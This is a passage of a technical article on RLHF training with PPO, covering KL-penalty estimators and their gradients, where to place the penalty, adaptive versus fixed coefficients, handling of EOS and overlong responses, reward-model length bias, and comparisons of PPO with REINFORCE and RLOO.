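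The true KL divergence is 0.028. The average of k1 equals it by definition. The average of k3 does too, because k3 adds $w-1$ to k1, and $w-1$ averages to zero. This is because the average of $w$ under the policy is the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1. The average of k2 is about 10% too high.

A single k1 value is negative whenever the policy samples a token to which it assigns a lower probability than the reference model does, which happens 70% of the time here. Only the expected value has to be zero or more. If the average over many large batches stays below zero, the code is probably computing probabilities for a different distribution from the one it sampled, for instance because it leaves out the sampling temperature.

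The k3 estimator is never negative and is usually much less noisy than k1. In this example, its standard deviation is 0.029, compared with 0.247 for k1. But k3 can lose its lower noise when the policy and reference model differ greatly, because $w$ has no upper limit. If the policy samples a token that it gave a probability of 0.0001 and the reference model gave 0.1, k1 is −6.9 and k3 is 992.

### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

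Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and differentiating a good estimate of its value does not necessarily give a good estimate of its gradient. The policy affects the average in two ways, by changing the estimate for each token and by changing how often each token comes up. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}}.$$

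Automatic differentiation produces only the first term when the estimate is in the loss, because it cannot differentiate through the sampling. If the estimate is in the reward, the code treats it as a constant, so the policy gradient produces only the second term.

For k1 the derivative is $\nabla\log\pi$, since the reference model is frozen. Its average is zero, for the same reason that a constant added to every reward cancels. k1 in the loss is therefore no penalty at all on average, only noise. The whole gradient must be in the second term, so k1 in the reward gives the right answer:

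$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right]=\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Differentiating k2 gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi$, the expression inside that average. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives the right gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. The gradient is exact only while the samples come from the current policy, which with four passes over each batch means only at the first gradient step.

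For k3 in the loss, the derivative is $(1-w)\nabla\log\pi$. The 1 averages out, which leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[w\,\nabla\log\pi]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of a different divergence, with the two models swapped. (Most writers call the original the reverse KL and the swapped one the forward KL, but some use the names the other way round.)

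The table gives each estimator's average gradient with respect to the first token's logit in the two-token example. The correct value is 0.113. A positive value means the penalty lowers the logit, as it should here because the policy makes this token too likely.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient if in the loss | Gradient if in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.113 |
| k2 | 0.031 | 0.113 | 0.015 |
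| k3 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.013 |

k3 in the reward is the most dangerous combination because it can push the wrong way. Suppose the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.1, below the reference model's 0.2. k1 for that token is −0.69, a rebate that encourages the policy to use it more. k3 is 0.31, while for the second token it is only 0.007. The penalty therefore falls on the token that has already become too rare, and training makes it rarer still.

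Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that several open-source projects and papers differentiate the estimates in this way. They regard the swapped divergence from k3 as a bug because it comes entirely from the $w-1$ term, which is there only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by 2 would leave the estimate's average unchanged but double the penalty.

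One simple fix is to multiply the gradient of the log-probability by k1, treated as a constant, which gives the same gradient as k2. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, list further estimators whose value and gradient are both correct. They also propose computing the divergence exactly over the most likely tokens and sampling only from the rest, which takes some extra memory but uses more of the two networks' predictions.

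### Charging a token for what comes after it

In a real response, the choice of one token changes the text that all later tokens follow, and so changes their KL terms too. The gradient for a whole response is

$$\nabla\,\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

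Each token is weighted by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. A token-by-token penalty in the loss keeps only the token's own log-ratio, even if it uses the k2 estimator.

The three-token response from the introduction to PPO has log-ratios of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. The full gradient of the KL penalty gives the tokens weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, while k2 in the loss gives them 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. The second token's weight differs in sign, so k2 raises that token's probability and the full gradient lowers it. The full gradient does so because it also counts the third token, which is less likely under the reference model than under the policy.

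PPO with k1 in the reward includes the later KL terms because the advantage sums later rewards (or, if $\lambda$ is below 1, relies partly on the value function's predictions of them).

Researchers disagree about whether including the later terms helps. Zhang and Ba argue that it does not for reasoning models, which have long responses and reliable rewards, and that the penalty should be a token-level term in the loss. Noise is one plausible reason. If each token's k1 had a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the two-token example, and the tokens were independent, the sum over 10,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of 25. At $\beta=0.05$, that is 1.25 reward points, more than the difference between a right and a wrong answer. For a 53-token summary, it is only 0.09 points. The argument is therefore much weaker for the short responses in early RLHF work.

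### Other effects of moving the penalty

The same $\beta$ can have a different strength in the loss because most programs normalise the advantages first. If the raw advantages have a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$ and the penalty is added after the division, the update follows

$$\frac{A}{\sigma_A}-\beta k=\frac{1}{\sigma_A}\big(A-\beta\,\sigma_A\,k\big).$$

With $\sigma_A=0.1$, a coefficient of 0.05 in the loss acts like 0.005 in the reward. The strength also changes during training if $\sigma_A$ does.

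PPO's clipping also affects the two placements differently. A penalty in the reward is part of the advantage, so when clipping removes a token from the update, it removes the penalty for that token too, while a penalty in the loss still applies. PPO code computes the reward penalty once per batch but recomputes a loss penalty at every gradient step.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found a reason not to put the penalty in GRPO's reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify the penalty. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, $\beta$ is 0.001, and four answers have drifted by 5 nats and four by 15. The penalties are 0.005 and 0.015, which normalisation turns into advantages of 1 and −1. The penalty now has as much influence as correctness has in a group where half the answers are wrong. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.0001 would leave these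 advantages the same, because the normalisation cancels the change in scale.

Yao and colleagues instead compute GRPO's advantages from the answer checker alone, then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios for the current token and all later ones. In their main large-model experiment on maths problems, this raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct, and the policy drifted less than with the usual penalty in the loss. PPO uses a value model and does not divide rewards group by group, so its reward can combine the score and the penalty without this problem.

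### What the experiments found

The widest comparison is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward for a correct final answer. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. They tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, but did not test k2. They computed advantages by comparing five responses to each problem, without a value model.

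| Placement | Expected effect | Training on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct gradient | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No penalty, added noise | Unstable in several runs, including three of the four with Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Incorrect gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every β, with both models |
| k3 in the loss | Swapped divergence, token by token | Stable |

The failures match the derivations. The two stable combinations were k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's average score with k1 in the reward was higher by a relative 6% on held-out maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's relative gain was larger on maths (16%) than on science (4%). Scores were averaged over 32 answers per question and three seeds.

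In a shorter experiment with Qwen at $\beta=0.1$, Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for k3. Every version with a correct gradient did better than using k3 only in the loss. Using k1 in the reward worked best on maths, and using k3 in both places worked best on the science questions.

These comparisons hold $\beta$ constant, but the same $\beta$ does not guarantee the same penalty strength. Accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose with either method, so an estimator that restrains the policy more strongly at the same $\beta$ would score worse for that reason alone. Shah and colleagues found that the swapped divergence stayed lower with k3 in the loss, while the policy's entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. They say neither measurement explains the difference in accuracy.

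Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against KL for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the same MATH problems. The penalty from k1 in the loss had no effect, so those runs drifted furthest from the reference model for a given reward. k3 and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves at a $\beta$ of 0.001. Tang and Munos suggest this is because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two divergences are nearly equal.

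In a second experiment, the models started far apart and the estimators gave very different results. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, with no reward. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, but using k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Adding the later tokens' terms reduced it faster, and reducing the noise in those terms helped further.

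The ranking is different for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in several rounds instead of writing from left to right and so have no simple probability for each token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han et al., 2025) therefore applied the estimators to approximate probabilities of whole responses. On Sudoku, training was stable with k2, collapsed with k1 and stagnated with k3. A log-ratio of −10 is not unusual for a whole response, and it makes k3's $w$ about 22,000. The k1 result agrees with the theory and with the MATH runs.

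### Adaptive and fixed coefficients

The 2019 code adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the KL near a target. On the style tasks $\beta$ started at 0.15 and the target was 6 nats per response. After each iteration the code updated the coefficient by

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+\frac{N}{H}\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{KL}}{6}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in the batch and $H$, the horizon, is 10,000. With about a thousand responses per batch, $\beta$ can change by at most 2% per iteration, and it takes about 35 iterations to double.

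The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the KL starts at zero and the controller begins by reducing the penalty. If the KL stayed below 4.8 for 50 iterations, $\beta$ would fall from 0.15 to about 0.055. The controller also responds slowly to a sudden rise in the KL, because the clip limits the increase in $\beta$ to 2% per iteration for any KL above 7.2, even in the GPT-2 XL run whose KL reached 17.5.

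Many later programs keep $\beta$ fixed. Zheng and colleagues and the 2024 replication both used 0.05. A fixed coefficient keeps the objective the same for the whole run, so the penalised rewards at iterations 100 and 1,000 are comparable. A controller changes the objective during the run, and its KL target has to suit the length of the responses, since 6 nats is 0.25 per token over 24 tokens but only 0.006 over 1,000.

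With a learned reward, the choice between a fixed $\beta$ and a controller also affects how the policy responds to the reward model's mistakes. At a fixed $\beta$, the extra score from an overrated response can offset the KL penalty for extra drift. A controller would respond to that drift by increasing $\beta$. In the two small runs of the 2024 replication that over-optimised, the 2019 controller would have multiplied $\beta$ by about seven for every 100 iterations with the KL above 7.2. It would have done the same if the drift had improved the responses, because it measures only the distance. A controller also lets researchers compare two tricks at about the same KL.

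### Checkable answers and learned rewards

Many projects that train on checkable answers leave the penalty out. Shah and colleagues cite the argument that this lets the policy explore further and saves the memory the reference model needs. Their own results give some support for leaving it out. Lower coefficients did better on MATH, and when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did best.

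The penalty helped in asynchronous training, where the samples are stale. Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model asynchronously on an arithmetic puzzle, with three levels of delay and $\beta=0.005$. Training was unstable without a penalty, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised it. The reward was exact, so the penalty was compensating for a weakness in the optimisation. They note that periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without the penalty.

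Zhang and Ba update the reference model continuously by making its weights a running average of the policy's. With this change and their estimator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% accuracy on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves from its starting point. That is enough if the purpose is stability and the checker is reliable. With a reward model, however, the policy can drift away from the kind of text compared in the reward model's training data, which a penalty toward the frozen SFT model discourages.

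Zheng and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a learned reward and called it critical to PPO's stability. With a coefficient of 0.05, training could continue for longer, and the metrics no longer drifted late in training as they had with clipping alone. One of those metrics was the KL itself, which the penalty lowers by construction, so the steadier response length and perplexity are better evidence of stability. In their experiments, response quality could improve considerably while the KL stayed almost at zero. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its predictions varied, could also stabilise long runs, but it was very sensitive to its settings and had no clear advantage over the KL penalty.

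They contrast this with Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, which used a coefficient of 0.001 and saw no significant effect from the penalty. The two findings are compatible. At 0.001, the penalty for a policy that has drifted by 20 nats is 0.02 points. If two responses differ by that much in a reward model's raw units, labellers would choose the better one 50.5% of the time. At 0.05, the penalty for the same drift is 1 point, which corresponds to 73%. Differences in reward scale make the exact ratio uncertain, but a penalty fifty times smaller could easily be too weak to notice.

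The estimator comparisons above all used checkable answers, except the imitation experiment, which had no reward. The derivations do not involve the reward, so with a reward model, k1 in the loss still does not act as a penalty and k3 in the reward can still push the policy the wrong way. Using k3 in the loss gave similar results to the correct gradient, but this is less certain to carry over because it depends on the policy staying close to the reference model and on what the reward encourages.

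A simplified case shows why the swapped divergence could matter more with a learned reward. Treat a whole response as a single choice. The policy that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times each divergence is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}):\;\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad\qquad \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi):\;\pi=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{c-r},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives some odd response a probability of one in a million, the reward model scores it half a point above everything else, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Under the usual penalty, the best policy produces the odd response 2% of the time. Under the swapped one, it does so 90% of the time.

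The usual divergence penalizes the policy for writing what the reference model would hardly ever write, so producing this response 90% of the time incurs a penalty of about 12 nats. The swapped divergence penalizes it for no longer writing what the reference model usually writes, and the remaining 10% is enough to keep that penalty down to 2.3 nats. The swapped divergence therefore makes it easier for the policy to learn a correct proof that the reference model rarely finds, but gives less protection against a response that scores well only because of a flaw in the reward model. In a real program, k3 acts on one token at a time, so the numbers would differ, and measuring the effect would require a comparison at equal KL with an outside judge. Until someone has done that for a given setup, k1 in the reward is the safer choice for PPO with a learned reward, since it applies the penalty that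 the objective specifies.

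## Ending the response, and its length

A language model can keep producing tokens indefinitely, so PPO code needs a rule for where a response should end and a reward for responses that don't end there. OpenAI's 2019 rule suited continuations of 24 tokens. Later programs kept one part of it, a fixed reward of −1, although the task and the reward scale had changed.

### Cutting at a full stop

In the 2019 program, the policy always samples 24 tokens, even if one of them is an EOS token. The program then finds the first full stop at or after token 16 and replaces everything after it with padding. The reward model scores the shortened text. If there is no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, the program replaces the score with −1. Ziegler and colleagues, quoted in Huang and colleagues' 2023 replication, explain that the full stop was a crude stand-in for the end of a sentence, chosen because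 it was easy to build into the training loop and made the labellers' job somewhat easier.

A continuation whose only full stop is at token 10 therefore gets −1, however good the text is. One with full stops at tokens 18 and 23 is cut after token 18 and loses its last six tokens. PPO still updates the probabilities of those six tokens, although they can't affect the score. An accurate value model would give them advantages close to zero apart from the KL terms, so this does little harm.

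The second purpose of the −1 penalty was to replace reward model scores that weren't based on human judgement. Labellers saw only continuations that had passed the full-stop test, so the reward model never learned from any that had failed it.

On the normalised scale used in 2019, −1 was one standard deviation below the starting model's average score. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 16% of the starting model's continuations would score lower.

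### Cutting at the EOS token

In the summarisation recipe, the policy ends its response by generating an EOS token. The 2024 replication samples 53 tokens, cuts the text at the first EOS token, and uses the reward model's output at that token as the score. A response without an EOS token gets −1.

The two replications describe OpenAI's summarisation code differently. According to the 2023 post, the code stops sampling at the EOS token and reads the score one position before it. The 2024 paper suggests that the code always samples 48 tokens and truncates the text afterwards. The position of the score matters more than when sampling stops, because stopping early only saves computation on text the program would discard anyway.

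A reward model that processes text from left to right can't use later tokens when it computes its output at a given token. Its output at the last word of a summary is therefore the same whether the policy stopped there or reached the length limit. Code that takes the score at that word needs a separate check to distinguish the two cases. The output at the EOS token can also reflect that the policy ended the summary.

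Either position works if reward-model training used it too, because the comparison loss trains only the output at that position. For the summary that ended "leave me alone?", reading the score one position too early would lower it by 0.41, and two positions too early by 2.48, without raising an error. Huang and colleagues note that a different special token could also mark the end. They cite Andrej Karpathy's remark that newer OpenAI systems read the reward at a token reserved for it.

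### Why padding needs its own token

GPT-2 has no padding token, because its pretraining packed texts end to end. Many programs reuse the EOS token as padding, which can break all three stages of RLHF.

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss skips padding. If the EOS token has the same ID as the padding token, the loss skips it too, and the model never learns to end a summary. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Under the −1 rule, PPO would then start with nearly the same reward for every response and have little to learn from.

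The 2024 code reads the score at the position just before the first padding token. If padding and EOS share an ID, the code treats the EOS token as the first padding token and reads the score one token too early. In PPO, a mask that removes padding by ID then also removes the EOS token, so training loses the policy's decision to stop and the reward attached to it.

A separate padding token avoids all of these errors. OpenAI's 2019 program used an ID outside the vocabulary for this. Code can also record each response's length and build its masks from that. The errors in fine-tuning and in the PPO mask are as harmful with an answer checker as with a reward model, but the misplaced score occurs only with a reward model.

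### When not finishing pays better

In the summarisation recipe, a score of −1 doesn't mean what it did in 2019, because scores are now shifted so that the human-written reference summaries average 0, and the standard deviation isn't 1. If the largest reward models' scores for the references followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation as their scores on validation data, 1.91, about 30% of the references would score below −1.

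The scores for the 2024 replication's two Reddit posts show how the value of the penalty changes during training.

| Who wrote the two summaries | Scores | Average | −1 compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B fine-tuned model | −3.42, −3.99 | −3.70 | 2.70 higher |
| Humans (references) | −1.66, 1.34 | −0.16 | 0.84 lower |
| 1B model after PPO | 2.87, 1.33 | 2.10 | 3.10 lower |

Huang and colleagues don't state whether these scores include the shift that sets the references' average to 0. They probably do. Reward models of that size averaged 4.78 on validation data, and on that scale a reference at −1.66 would lie more than three standard deviations below the mean. (A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model produced the scores, while the 1-billion-parameter policy trained against a smaller one, so its own rewards may have looked different.)

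If these two posts are typical, a response that never ends would at first count as a good one, even after the shift. The KL penalty would do little to prevent such responses. If the fine-tuned model leaves 1% of its summaries unfinished, a policy that writes only unfinished summaries has a KL of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, which subtracts 0.23 points from its reward at $\beta=0.05$. It gains 2.42 points over a finished summary at −3.42.

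The policies in the replication still learned to end their summaries, probably for two reasons. The fine-tuned model already ended nearly all of its summaries, so PPO rarely sampled unfinished ones, and finished summaries soon scored well above −1. The first reason would not apply to a starting model that often runs past the limit, and the second would not apply if the reward model's scores stayed low.

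The penalty score of −1 can even be higher than the reward model's own score. For the same posts, the pretrained model kept writing without producing an EOS token, and the reward model scored its text −6.72 and −7.42. Replacing those scores with −1 raises them by about 6 points. However, the reward model's training doesn't ensure that unfinished text scores this low, and PPO might find unfinished text that scores high.

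TRL's PPO code has an option, `missing_eos_penalty`, that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of an unfinished response instead of replacing the score. Adding a constant to all the reward model's scores then affects finished and unfinished responses equally, but the reward still includes the model's output for an unfinished response, which no comparison has trained. Replacing the score with a number below the lowest finished score in the batch avoids that unreliable output, and the number moves with the scale of the scores.

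### Overlong answers with an answer checker

A checker can grade an unfinished answer, usually as wrong, so every answer gets a reward. But a correct line of reasoning may reach the length limit before it is finished. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats the penalty for such answers as noise in the reward.

Its first remedy, overlong filtering, leaves truncated responses out of the loss. The second, a soft penalty, lowers the reward gradually as a response approaches the limit. For a response of $L$ tokens, a limit $L_{\max}$ and a buffer $B$, the penalty is

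$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le L_{\max}-B\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-B)-L}{B} & L_{\max}-B<L\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1 & L>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

The DAPO runs used a limit of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384. Before the penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one of 20,480 tokens earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns.

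This ordering depends on the reward scale, as the −1 for a missing EOS token does. If wrong answers receive 0 instead of −1, the same penalty means a correct answer at the length limit scores no higher than a short wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore halves the penalty when it applies DAPO's rule to rewards of 0 and 1.

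DAPO's code builds on verl, and other projects use its reward manager with their own settings. In *ReSPO* (2026), the penalty starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at 8,192. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses a buffer of 2,048 tokens and a penalty factor of 1.0, and gives −2 when a response has no boxed answer. A response that fills the budget without reaching an answer therefore gets −3, compared with −1 for a wrong answer well within the limit.

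The evidence for these methods is mixed. In DAPO's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, filtering raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. A change to the ratio clip then raised it to 38%, and adding the soft penalty raised it to 41%. Each step was added to the previous ones, so the figures don't show what either method would do alone. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither method helped a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest responses there, and the soft penalty produced the shortest.

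Whether it helps to filter out truncated answers seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that filtering helped in a training stage with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but that in the last stage, at 32,000, training without it gave better and shorter answers. Many answers cut off at a tight limit may be on the right track, whereas more of those cut off at a generous limit have probably gone wrong and should get a low reward. The same paper notes that filtering had no clear benefit in another project, Skywork-OR1, even at 8,000 tokens.

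Filtering could also work with a reward model, because it avoids inventing a score for unfinished text. But it removes the incentive to finish, which is risky if the reward model favours long responses.

### Why a reward model's preference for length matters

*Cliff* (2026) gives a simple account of how GRPO changes length. A positive advantage on an ordinary token makes continuing more likely, and one on the EOS token makes stopping more likely. GRPO gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. If every token has equal weight and every response finishes, the net push towards length is

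$$\Phi=\sum_i A_iL_i.$$

With a checker that grades answers only as right or wrong, extra words alone don't raise the reward, and $\Phi$ is positive exactly when correct answers are longer on average than wrong ones.

With graded scores from a reward model, the same sum becomes $N\rho\,\sigma_L$, where $N$ is the number of responses in the group, $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of their lengths and $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length. If the reward model gives longer text higher scores, training therefore lengthens responses even when the extra text adds nothing. PPO uses a value model's prediction instead of the group average, but it also raises the probability of responses that score above that prediction.

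In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of answers to open questions, Stack derives its preferences from upvotes on a technical forum, and RLCD generates its preferences automatically. They sorted responses into 20-token length groups and compared scores before and after PPO within each group. The average gain within groups estimates the improvement that longer responses can't explain.

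| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. The estimates of how much length contributed on WebGPT and Stack are uncertain, because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a KL coefficient three times as large, the lengths overlapped more, but the share of the WebGPT gain not explained by length rose only to 15%.

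Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close the response came to a target length. A simulated judge preferred the resulting policies to the fine-tuned model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. The judge may favour longer responses, but this can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and did better than picking the longest of eight fine-tuned responses, which averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The length-trained policy also did worse on WebGPT and RLCD without a KL penalty. They suggest that the penalty kept the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself.

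The preference data only slightly favored longer responses. Always choosing the longer WebGPT response would match the labels 56% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation but left the reward model with 53% accuracy, barely better than chance. Balancing worked much better on Stack, where PPO responses shrank to 148 tokens and the judge preferred them to ordinary PPO's responses 57% of the time.

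PPO's gains don't always come from length alone. In the 2024 summarisation replication, PPO beat the fine-tuned model at every relative length. The replication's 53-token limit also left the policy much less room to exploit a preference for length.

### Newer reward models

Recent reward models have a weaker and less uniform length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths problems. Each test compared a wrong answer with a correct one, in either a concise version (about 170 words) or a padded one (about 480). An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently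 overcorrected.

On a general benchmark, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for one of the newer models. These figures pool different prompts, so they include cases where a prompt needs a longer answer. Among responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for $\Phi$, the absolute correlation averaged 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues' reward models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, though on different prompts and responses.

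Penalizing length during training can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO against one of the newer reward models, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended.

The penalised policies also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A shorter response is therefore not enough to show that a length penalty worked. Singhal and colleagues' penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of their three datasets, and on the third, the judge preferred ordinary PPO.

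### Which rules a new task needs

Sampling exactly 24 tokens, cutting at a full stop and requiring that full stop to come after token 16 all kept the continuations short and tidy for labellers. A new task can drop all three, whether its reward is fixed or comes from a reward model.

If a reward model was trained only on finished text, the code must read the score at the position used in training, and unfinished responses must earn less than finished ones. The value given to unfinished responses need not be −1, which made sense on the 2019 scale but needs checking against the actual scores on any other. Logging the share of responses without an EOS token, along with the average score of those with one, would show whether the penalty is working.

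With an answer checker, the ordinary reward already penalizes unfinished answers, so the choice to add an overlong penalty depends on its effects on noise and compute. With a reward model, the length limit also caps how much the policy can gain from the model's bias toward long text. Raising the limit from 53 tokens to 2,000 for a chat model removes most of that protection, even if every other setting stays the same.

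## What happens when parts of PPO are removed

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing one setting inside PPO. Some researchers have instead removed whole components, such as the value model or the ratio clip, and compared the trained models' responses. If a simpler algorithm does as well with a learned reward, the removed components and the tricks for tuning them were unnecessary in that setup.

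### From PPO to REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. Applied to language models, it can treat a whole response as one action and update the policy in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $R$ is the penalised reward and $b$ a baseline, such as the running average of all rewards so far. Every token gets the same weight, so the algorithm needs no value model, no GAE and no ratio clip. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

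$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested these algorithms with learned rewards. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and on the HH-RLHF chatbot dialogues, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogues alone. They initialized the reward models from the SFT models and trained them on about 93,000 summary comparisons and 112,000 dialogue comparisons. GPT-4 compared the policies' outputs on 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries or, for dialogue, with the responses that labellers had preferred.

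The experiments also included an intermediate algorithm, vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the value model as a baseline but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and drops the probability ratio and its clip. The first three result columns give win rates in per cent.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Average tokens, dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
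| PPO | Value model | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Value model, λ = 1 | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | Running average | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO | Other responses | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO | Other responses | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

RLOO's lead over PPO comes from several changes. Moving from PPO to vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the value model, adds 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Moving from there to REINFORCE, which replaces the value model with a running average, adds only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. RLOO gains more, but after the same number of training steps it has learned from two or four times as many responses. The table is therefore weak evidence against having a value model and stronger evidence against how PPO used it.

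Separate training curves for the Llama model suggest that $\lambda$ was the main problem. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, while removing the clip made no meaningful difference.

### The argument from a strong start

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute these results to the policy's starting point. A robot's policy usually starts out random, so its gradient estimates are noisy and one bad update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model starts out with most of its probability on a few tokens. After the first token of a response, the Llama SFT model gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely token and more than 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They conclude that gradient noise is a minor problem in RLHF, and that using a biased value model to reduce it does more harm than good.

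Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their runs, partly because they took only two gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which keeps the probability ratios close to 1. Clipping may still be necessary when samples are reused more often.

The dialogue responses were also short. The noise in a sum of token-level KL terms grows with length, so a strong initial policy may not be enough for reasoning thousands of tokens long.

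### How good was the PPO baseline?

PPO's dialogue responses with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, and the win rate rises with response length across all five rows of the table. GPT-4 may favour longer answers, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's. But PPO also scored lower on the reward model it was trained against, so its optimisation had gone worse too. One possible cause is that a poor value model pushes the policy to stop early when $\lambda$ is below 1. The longer responses at $\lambda=1$ fit this explanation, although the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

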